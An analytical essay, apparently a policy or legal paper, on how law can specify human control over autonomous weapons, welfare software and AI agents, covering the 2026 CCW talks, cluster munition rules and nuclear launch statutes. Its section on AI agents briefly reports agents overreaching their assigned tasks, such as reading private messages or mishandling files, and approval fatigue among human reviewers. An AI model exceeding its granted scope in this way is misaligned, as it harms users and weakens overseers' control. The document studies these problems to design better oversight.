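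Suppose a satellite image shows four launchers parked in a wood, and staff send munitions to destroy them. The staff chose those particular launchers and could check what was next to them. If they instead send a munition to attack any launcher in the valley, they have chosen only a type of target, and the munition selects the vehicle. The distinction is sensible because it depends on whether anyone had the chance to consider the actual targets.

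An order to attack "the launchers of the third battalion" is harder to classify. The commander's staff have identified the battalion, but the munition compares shapes and cannot tell that battalion's launchers from anyone else's, so in practice it searches for a class of target. A drafter could resolve this by counting a group as specific only if people have located its members or the weapon can recognise them.

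It is also unclear how the distinction fits with the capability test. The munition sent to the wood can still search a valley for launchers. It is therefore a LAWS on every mission if capability decides, but not on this mission if the choice of targets decides. The chair told delegates to read the two sentences "together and consistently" but didn't explain how. His understanding is also only a statement at a meeting. Courts can use such statements to help interpret a treaty, but the treaty's words carry more weight, and the states that write the eventual instrument may not adopt his understanding.

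The distinction matters because attackers already have a duty under IHL to do everything feasible to verify their targets. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object, not to a category. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish whether the sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. On this view, the officials who approved launchers as a type of target verified nothing about the vehicle the munition hits. An army could reply that the munition's own comparison counts as verification, or that nothing more was feasible once the munition was out of contact. The second reply is weak if the army could have used a munition with a radio link.

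### The clause on human control

The December text stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that LAWS comply with international law, in particular IHL. The phrase combines "judgement", the word used in the American directive, with "control", the word used by campaigners. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of judgement and control to vary. The text says that states "should" ensure this control through measures including the five it lists.

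By September the measures were in paragraph 36. The table gives the December version of each measure and what became of it. It draws on delegates' statements; Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which describes the draft under discussion on 1 September; and the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for IHL.

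| Measure in December 2025 | What became of it by 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethics | In the draft of 1 September; the adopted report does not mention ethics |
| Effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Limits still in the draft of 1 September |
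| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | In the draft of 1 September; missing from the adopted report, according to France |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | In the draft of 1 September |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Restriction to military objects gone by July |

Judging by delegates' general descriptions of the final result, the negotiations preserved the principle of human control better than the instructions for applying it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair listed a requirement of control and human judgment, a specification of how people exercise it, and "relevant measures". Italy's delegate said people could exercise it "directly or indirectly". Panama's delegate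 regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control.

The word "indirectly" could be important, because an army might argue that the munition's operator indirectly controls which vehicle it hits by choosing the area and the type of target. The campaign group Article 36 coined the term "meaningful human control" to rule out that sort of control.

The position of the word "human" may matter too. On 1 September Human Rights Watch strongly recommended attaching it to both "judgment" and "control". In the transcripts, the chair, the American delegate and the Turkish delegate all refer to "control and human judgment", in which only the judgment is clearly human. No delegation seems to have argued that a machine could exercise the control, and Human Rights Watch still described the adopted report as affirming human control. But a treaty drafter could remove the doubt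 by writing "human control and human judgment".

Even the more detailed December version would have restricted the munition very little. The munition operates under a commander, searches a set area for one type of target for up to forty minutes, attacks once and doesn't alter its own mission. Nobody can recall it, but the deactivation measure said "and/or", so a mechanism that destroyed the munition after forty minutes would have been enough. The army would still have had to ensure that those responsible could "adequately" anticipate its effects, but that is hardly more exact than "context-appropriate". The text required limits on duration and area but gave no numbers, so a forty-hour limit would also have met the duration requirement.

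Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December text did not prohibit weapons for lacking human control. The text did prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems whose effects an army could not anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It thus treated human control as a means of complying with that law rather than as a requirement for the sake of dignity.

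### What was lost and who removed it

Observers agree more about what the negotiators removed than about why. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The negotiators removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the relevant law from international law in general to international humanitarian law. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, without naming them. The American delegate attributed the gaps to lack of time and gave the review of modified weapons as an example. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the United States is a neutral witness, since the first campaigns for a treaty and the second took part in the negotiations.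 Both accounts may be partly true, since late objections also use up time.

The requirement that weapons be predictable and explainable was dropped twice. An early rolling text called on states to ensure that a weapon's effects were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use. The December text left this out, but it was back by July in a paragraph about how LAWS operate. On 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard these as agreed terms under IHL or as having a shared interpretation. He added an explanation of each term in that context. The adopted report omits the terms.

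The chair removed another paragraph because delegations disagreed about its verb. The December version said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring lethal autonomous weapons systems that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. A clearer definition of "manufacturing" would not have resolved this disagreement.

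The ICRC proposed two rules that were more exact. One would have banned LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The first part closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. Engineers know what a target profile represents, so they could tell beforehand whether their design was lawful. The munition would be allowed because its target profiles represent vehicles, even though it also kills the people inside them.

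The second proposal would have restored the limit to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC wanted this limit because other objects can change status. A civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. This rule would allow the munition too, since a missile launcher is always military. After the talks in November, the ICRC was still calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The diplomats had precise wording for such a ban in August but could not agree to adopt it.

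### Meaning and obligation

Disputes about what a text means need different solutions from disputes about whether to be bound by it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an objection would remain if everyone knew exactly what the words meant.

Russia would still object to an international definition of control, however clear, because it would take away the discretion that Russia wants to keep. Its delegate agreed that human control is important for compliance with international humanitarian law, but thought each state should decide on the specific forms and methods. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

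Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It reads "must" in the text as reflecting only duties a state already has, and it is not a party to the First Additional Protocol. It also stated that "control and human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Turkey understood paragraph 36(d), as it stood that afternoon, to allow a weapon to navigate and protect itself within parameters that a person had already authorised, a question of meaning that a drafter could settle in a sentence.

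The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment as a critical advance. It wanted further work on how international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and it wanted states to share their practices voluntarily. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol. Its delegate argued that humans must always remain in control, and that without legal clarity there would be "a myriad of national approaches". Both governments could accept the same text because it did not yet oblige either to do anything.

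| Dispute | Would clearer wording settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a networked radar is part of a weapon | Largely |
| Where a group of targets becomes a class | Largely |
| Whether a weapon may navigate by itself within authorised limits | Yes |
| What "predictable" and "explainable" require | Partly |
| "Shall" or "should" in the paragraph on manufacture | No |
| Whether each state chooses its own form of control | No |
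| Whether to ban weapons that target people | No |

The two kinds of dispute can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because a government that doesn't want a rule may find it less embarrassing to call the rule unclear. Governments also sometimes agree to wording they would reject as law. France and Portugal reminded colleagues that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal's delegate thought this left more room for flexibility. Some states may therefore have accepted paragraph 25 only because it wasn't binding, so its adoption is fairly weak evidence that they would accept the same definition as law.

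### The decision of November 2026

At their Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, the CCW's parties considered whether rules on AI weapons should have legal force. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, had proposed in October that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a draft protocol within a year. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called on states to negotiate an instrument.

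The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. The conference's president told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported binding rules and that the United States and Russia opposed them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, also lists Israel as an opponent and puts the number of supporters at around 100.

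The experts will work through 2027 and 2028, then recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

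According to Anews, the mandate covers the application and implementation of IHL, along with other possible measures. States that want human control as a requirement in its own right will have to present it as a way of applying IHL or argue for it under "other possible measures". Consensus also gives the most reluctant party much influence over how precise the text can be, and a state opposed to new duties may accept only a vague clause.

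### Counting submunitions

States have written much more exact law on weapons when they regulated the object and not the human's relation to it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, bans weapons that scatter smaller explosive devices, called submunitions, over an area. Many of these fail to explode and later kill civilians who step on them or pick them up. Article 2(2)(c) excludes a munition from the ban if it has all of the following characteristics:

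- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A manufacturer can apply this test when designing a weapon, and an inspector can apply it by taking the weapon apart and weighing its parts. Neither needs to know what a soldier was thinking. The SMArt 155, a shell with two submunitions that scan for armoured vehicles, is generally regarded as outside the ban.

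The third characteristic is awkward for supporters of human control because the drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard. A device that seeks out a tank is less likely to hit everything around it. The gunner doesn't choose the tank, and the convention doesn't require him to. The convention is therefore exact partly because it leaves out the question that the diplomats in Geneva are trying to answer.

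The numbers are also somewhat arbitrary. A munition with nine submunitions can be lawful and one with ten cannot, though the tenth adds little danger. The drafters accepted this because the numbers are a proxy for how many duds a weapon will leave behind, which is harder to measure. A limit on the failure rate would have fitted the purpose better, but a rate measured on a test range can be misleading. In southern Lebanon in 2006, submunitions with self-destruct devices failed far more often than their makers' tests had suggested.

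Such a definition was possible because the harm was well documented and came from physical features that anybody could count or weigh, the drafters knew which existing weapons they wanted to keep, and the negotiating states wanted a ban. Norway had started separate talks after the CCW's parties failed to agree in 2006 on a mandate to negotiate one, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the resulting convention. The definition binds only the states that have joined. Lithuania left in 2025, citing its security rather than any difficulty understanding the definition.

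A convention on autonomous weapons could set similar numerical limits on search area and flight time. Negotiators would find these limits harder to choose because, unlike a submunition's weight, the danger posed by a given search area and flight time depends partly on who is in the area.

### Who may launch a nuclear weapon

American legislators have also defined human control more exactly when they had a single decision in mind. In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal spending on the use of an autonomous weapon that is not under meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for that purpose. It defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner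 of use. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

This definition specifies what the human must control, which the phrase "meaningful human control" alone does not. Under it, the operator of the search munition without a radio link lacks meaningful human control, because he controls when it launches and where it searches but not which vehicle it selects.

The bill's definition of human control is so strict that it nearly contradicts the bill's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. If a human controls the selection and engagement of every target, the weapon has no targets left to select. The clause would in effect have banned autonomous nuclear launch, which was presumably what its sponsors wanted. Few armed forces would accept the same definition for conventional weapons, since it would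 also rule out the SMArt 155. The definition is also circular, because it explains "human control" as human control of certain things. It leaves open whether a president who approves a list of targets compiled by software controls their selection.

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards listed include checking communications from those in command, and the principle that carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

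Those three words are more exact than anything in the Geneva texts. A positive action is something a person does, so letting a countdown run out would not count. That rules out a system in which humans are merely on the loop for the launch. The section also names the president as the one who decides. It is less exact about proof, and it attaches no penalty to the policy it states. Someone who thought the Pentagon had departed from that policy would probably have to complain to Congress rather than to a court.

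Drafters could be this specific because they were describing an arrangement that already existed. The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and military crews must authenticate the order and take separate physical steps to carry it out. Kaplow's reasoning would ordinarily favour a standard over a rule for an act this rare, but the armed forces had worked out the rule decades before, and the consequences of a mistake would justify the effort.

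Governments also had less to lose by agreeing to human control of nuclear weapons. An army that needs human approval for each strike fears that its enemy will be faster, but a state whose submarines can retaliate days later gains little by letting software decide in seconds. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although their governments have not agreed on a common rule for conventional weapons.

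These provisions are exact only about the end of the process. If software that analyses radar and satellite data reports an attack and the president has ten minutes to respond, he can take a positive action without having any information of his own with which to question the warning. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon went further than section 1638 and committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends the commitment to early-warning software, but officials then have to decide which of the software's many outputs are critical.

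## Specifying human involvement in advance

Legislators could be exact about nuclear launch because presidents and crews already followed a fixed procedure. A legislature that regulates welfare software or search munitions must write its rule before it knows how well they will work or where people will use them. This gives rise to an argument against specifying human involvement by law at all:

1. The right degree of human involvement depends on how fast a system acts, what is at stake, how reliable it is and the circumstances of the case.
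2. Legislators don't know these things when they write the law.
3. A rule has to fix the degree of involvement beforehand.
4. Any rule will therefore often require too much involvement or too little.

The claim that the right degree of human involvement varies is largely true of review meant to catch mistakes. A caseworker who improves on the decisions of software that is right 90 per cent of the time may do harm when a better version is right 98 per cent of the time. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the form of involvement to the risk, with a human in the loop for high and medium risks and on the loop for low ones. They acknowledge that review can cause delay in an emergency, so the cases with the highest stakes may also leave the least time for a human. The right degree varies less when human involvement serves other purposes. If a claimant has a right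 to be heard by a person, the software's error rate is irrelevant, and a legislature can write the duty to provide that hearing into law today.

Legislators know some of the relevant facts, such as that a benefit denial can wait a day while the interception of a missile cannot, but they don't know how reliable future software will be or what it will encounter. EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will operate only in expected conditions, citing a Tesla that crashed in 2016 because it failed to register a white truck against a bright sky. It also warns against assuming that a system will pass unusual cases to a human, since the system may not detect that a case is unusual. Other people learn many of these facts later. The welfare office learns the error rate when it tests the software, and a commander knows the weather on the morning of a strike.

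A rule can specify how to determine the degree of human involvement without fixing the degree itself. "Caseworkers must review every denial unless tests in the past year showed that their review reduced accuracy" is a rule, even though what it requires depends on the test results. The drawback is that somebody has to run the tests, and the caseworkers' office will want to influence how they are done.

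A rule that is often wrong may still be worth having. A low speed limit outside a school is too strict at midnight, but drivers know what it is. In benefits decisions, an unnecessary review takes half an hour of a caseworker's time, while a missing one may leave a family without an income, so a drafter who is unsure can require review by default. That default is less helpful for weapons, because an operator may be less accurate than the munition, or may take so long that the enemy launcher fires first.

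### Why drafters leave gaps

Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. A car maker and its supplier cannot list everything that might happen over ten years, and some things they can foresee, such as how hard the supplier tries, are impossible to prove in court. Their contract is therefore incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that the key issue is then who holds the "residual rights of control", the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, the owner of the asset holds these rights. If the contract doesn't mention night shifts, for example, the factory's owner decides whether to run them.

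Human final authority can be a residual right, if software handles the cases its instructions cover and a person decides the rest. But the statute that creates this authority also has gaps. If it requires "meaningful" involvement without defining the term, the welfare office decides what that means until a claimant wins in court, which may take years. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1997 why a private prison company that keeps whatever it saves will cut costs too far wherever the contract cannot specify quality. This should worry a legislator, because an office that saves on wages has a similar reason to limit the attention its caseworkers give each case.

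The comparison is inexact because a supplier can refuse or renegotiate a bad contract, while the claimant and the people near a missile launcher never agreed to anything. That is a reason to give the right to fill the gaps to someone other than the organisation that runs the system.

### Orders given ahead of time

Commanders have long dealt with unforeseen events by approving actions in advance. A standing order may let a sentry fire in certain circumstances without calling an officer. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes a more formal version for autonomous weapons that act too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. A commander would watch simulations of the system, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and then sign an "advance control directive" on what it may do.

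Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients specify which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. She acknowledges ample evidence that these directives have not been linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. She hopes that weapons will do better, because designers can limit what a machine does and it will not change its mind about the agreement. But the second reason is also a risk, because a munition with no radio link cannot realise that whoever gave its orders never imagined its present situation, whereas a doctor reading a directive may realise this about a patient.

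Devitt also takes from medicine the idea that a directive is less valid if the person who signed it lacked relevant information. A drafter could use this idea to make a commander's approval of a munition invalid if he had not seen how it performed in similar terrain. The army's records would show what he had seen.

It also matters how much the person decided in advance. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) consider when a civilian who launches an autonomous cyber system takes a direct part in hostilities. The law already treats someone who lays a mine as directly causing the harm, even if the mine explodes much later. Saito and colleagues argue that this is because the person who laid the mine fixed at that time how it would select its victim. Someone who gives a system only a goal leaves it to generate the important decisions afterwards.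 They propose a five-level scale, from specifying the target, the method and every step to stating only an objective.

The scale suits a legal test because an investigator can apply it to the instructions alone, without reconstructing what the system did later. However, it combines the choice of target with the choice of method, and an instruction can specify one more fully than the other. The munition's operator fixed the method completely but chose only a class of target, so a drafter would need to grade the two separately. Saito and colleagues also concede that people could disguise an open-ended instruction by spreading it over a chain of narrower ones. Finally, causing a harm requires less than deciding on it. A person who lays a mine causes the death of whoever steps on it without deciding anything about that person.

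### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as opening files and sending messages. Suppose the welfare office has an agent check 1,000 claims a week, and the agent takes 50 actions per claim to compare records and write to employers. No caseworker can consider each of the resulting 50,000 actions a week.

Evidence suggests that people who must approve every action soon stop considering each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it,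 while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no work of their own at risk, so they may have tired sooner than developers who did. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time, so a long record of approvals may reflect fatigue more than trust.

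Many users give up approving altogether. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to repeated approval that commercial agents offer is often review by a language model, over which users have little or no control. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both.

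In an experiment, people who wrote their own rules beforehand blocked less overreach by a simulated AI assistant than people who did not. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise the assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages. Those asked to approve every action blocked about 60 per cent of this overreach, and those asked only about actions that a model had flagged blocked 54 per cent. Those who set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action blocked 40 per cent.

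The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the assistant later asked them about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, and the difference from the group with model review was not reliable after statistical correction. Participants also had nothing real at stake. Still, those in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a law should not accept a written policy, or a user's confidence in it, as proof that a person made a decision.

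*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even an alert person may be unable to judge a single action, because the action alone may not contain the information she needs. The welfare office's agent might be allowed to read medical records and to write to employers. If it mentions a diagnosis in a letter to an employer, a caseworker who approves only "send letter" will miss the problem.

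People seem to examine plans more closely than individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of these rejections are presumably about preferences rather than danger, so the figures don't prove that people catch more risks this way. But a plan shows what the actions are for. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a plan as one way to reduce fatigue. Another is to confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, and let it act freely there. This works only if somebody has set the limits correctly.

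### When prior approval counts as a decision

It seems reasonable to treat prior approval as a decision if the person knew enough to weigh the objections to the actions she approved, and if nothing has happened since that would have changed her answer. A court can use training records and test reports to check what she knew. It cannot easily check what would have changed her mind, so a statute needs limits that anyone can observe and that make it less likely she would have changed it. The figures in this table are illustrative.

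| Limit | Welfare agent | Search munition |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Check one claim; no power to suspend payment | One type of vehicle in a mapped area |
| Duration | Ten days | Five minutes of searching |
| Number of actions | 50, including at most three letters | One strike |
| Expiry of unused approval | When the software changes | When the software changes or the intelligence is six hours old |
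| Return to a human | Documents conflict or the claimant reports a change | Too many similar vehicles; abandon the search if there is no link |

Common software cannot yet enforce all of this, though researchers are working on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that permissions in OAuth, a widely used system, can let an agent read files but do not specify the purpose, limit the number of uses or expire when the task is done. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines permissions that hold only under stated conditions or until a stated time, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Other systems prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes letting users withdraw a permission at any time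 and see a log of what the agent did under it.

An office could undermine the limits by renewing every approval with one click on the tenth day, so the statute should require whoever renews an approval to look at a sample of what the agent did. The scope should name the task as well as the tools, since practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions.

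The duty to return to a human is the hardest to get right. It depends on the system detecting the change, so the triggers in the table are simple and the approval expires even if the system detects nothing. It also depends on the person paying attention. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, but by then the user may be as inattentive as the testers who refused one dangerous command in twenty. Users are more likely to make a considered decision if the system returns to them rarely and explains what has changed.

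### Forty minutes over a valley

Assumed figures can illustrate how much the limits matter for the munition. Suppose the valley contains no launcher and, when the munition is launched, no vehicle that resembles one. Three similar-looking vehicles, such as buses, then enter every hour. The munition examines each once and mistakes one in twenty for a launcher. If *n* is the expected number of such vehicles it meets and *p* is the probability of a mistake each time, the chance that it strikes one is roughly 1 − exp(−*np*).

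| Search | Similar vehicles expected | Chance of a wrong strike |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2 | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 0.25 | 1% |
| 40 minutes, after a closed road diverts traffic into the valley | 20 | 63% |
| 5 minutes, with the same diversion | 2.5 | 12% |
| 40 minutes, with the same diversion, but stopping after five vehicles | 20 | 23% |

A commander who approved the forty-minute search on the usual traffic figures decided, rightly or wrongly, to accept a 10 per cent risk of hitting the wrong vehicle if there was no launcher, but he never decided to accept a 63 per cent risk. The operator launched the same munition with the same orders in both cases, so nobody could tell from the orders alone whether the commander's approval still covered the strike.

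A shorter search reduces the risk and makes it less sensitive to surprises. Stopping the search after five vehicles also helps, and it works without a radio link. In normal traffic, this limit would cut short only about 5 per cent of searches.

A legislature could limit the expected number of similar vehicles and require the commander to record his estimate before the launch. This would work better than a limit of five minutes, which would be too strict for a desert where a similar vehicle passes once a day. It would also supply the number missing from the Geneva texts, which called for limits on duration and area but gave no figures. The commander could still underestimate the traffic, and an enemy might make the assumed error rate useless by disguising launchers as lorries.

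An operator who has eight seconds to abort a munition's attack over a communications link has no time to weigh the decision. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers a weapon of this kind and concludes that there must be guidelines on when a human can override it. Given an instruction such as "abort if you see a bus or anyone on foot", the operator would only have to recognise what is on the screen, because his superiors would have weighed the decision when they wrote the instruction.

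### Courts, ministers and standards bodies

A legislature can leave gaps for courts to fill. Judges know what happened in each case, and welfare disputes are common enough for patterns to emerge, as they have in the Australian cases on ministers who decided in a hurry. But rulings come years late, and only on points that somebody could afford to litigate. Few strikes reach a court, so judges would contribute little to the rules for munitions.

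Delegated regulations are faster. A minister or regulator can set a maximum caseload this year and change it when the software improves, and the office knows the limit in advance. The UK has given such a power to a minister, whose government also runs the benefits system. An independent regulator would have less reason to choose a limit that suits the government.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight in general terms, and harmonised technical standards are supposed to provide the detail. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard, authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission cited the delay when it proposed to postpone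 the duties on high-risk systems. Their draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency.

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the standards will settle all the difficult value judgments the Act leaves open. They propose that future standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold both the supplier and the user of a system accountable. Citing the latest research would keep the law up to date without new legislation. But the research is mixed, so a company might not know which findings it had to follow.

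Standard-setting is also open to capture. Companies that sell automated systems can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, and claimants' groups seldom can. The resulting standard would probably be one that existing products already meet. It would require an override button and a warning but wouldn't limit caseloads, because a limit would make the products less attractive to buyers. The legislature could reduce this risk by deciding itself how many errors are acceptable and leaving engineers to specify how to measure them. People also need to be able to read the standards, which publishers usually sell. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest can require free access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

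### Testing people and software together

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict only "solely" automated decisions, some emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green found that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty software, because having a human involved reassures the public and gives the agency someone to blame.

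Green thinks better training and design would help only so much. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

He proposes that an agency first justify using the software at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, should be banned however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If the decision needs much discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the software can do most of the work. In the other two cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

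The agency would then test people and software together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with its own staff. It would publish the results, and a democratically accountable body would have to approve the system before the agency could use it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get council approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how its staff used the software.

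This proposal answers much of the argument from unforeseeability. The legislature doesn't have to know the right degree of involvement, because the agency has to find it and produce evidence before anyone is affected. The proposal also makes the agency's leaders answerable instead of the caseworker. But Green leaves the meaning of "improves" to the context, and a statute would need a more precise test. It could require, for example, that caseworkers using the software make fewer wrong denials on test files than either the caseworkers or the software alone.

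The test adds a moderate amount of work for a large office. If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 test files will contain about 100 wrong recommendations. If caseworkers catch 60 of those, the true rate probably lies between 50 and 70 per cent, which is precise enough to be useful. At 30 minutes per file, the test takes 500 hours, plus the time experts need to establish the right answers. An office with 100,000 denials a year would need 50,000 hours to review them all properly, so the 500 hours would add 1 per cent. A small council with 2,000 claims a year would spend half as much time on the test as on its real reviews. Councils could share a test, though their caseworkers and claimants may differ.

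A more serious objection is that people may behave differently in tests. Caseworkers who know they are being watched will probably read more carefully. A short test is also misleading. Anthropic's testers refused 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on but only 5 per cent later, and a trial that stopped early would have missed the fall. The test should last as long as a normal shift, with the normal caseload and targets, and the office should afterwards plant wrong recommendations in ordinary work to see whether the results hold.

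Green argues that even if oversight worked perfectly, it would make it harder to object to a system that was unjust for other reasons, such as one that extends surveillance. He therefore wants the agency to justify using the software before it tests the reviewers, and wants the public to vote on that use.

### Making the organisation prove its case

A legislature can also decide who loses when evidence is missing. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a term the better-informed party dislikes, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. A statute could similarly presume that a denial of benefits was automated unless the welfare office produced its test results, its caseloads and the limits it had set on the software.

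The statute would still need to specify how much proof the office must provide, or the presumption would only postpone the dispute over "meaningful". It could treat a denial as a human decision if the office had passed a test within the past year and the caseworker's workload was no heavier than during the test. The claimant could rebut this presumption with evidence about her own file, such as a log showing that nobody had opened it.

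The prosecution must prove guilt in a criminal trial, so the court cannot place the burden of proof on the munition's operator. The law could instead place a burden on the defence ministry when it seeks approval for the weapon. No unit would receive the munition without published test standards and recorded limits on its use. The operator would then commit an offence only if he knowingly launched it outside those limits, which he could check beforehand. If the limits were too wide, prosecutors would have to consider whether the commander who set them was at fault, given the test results he had seen.
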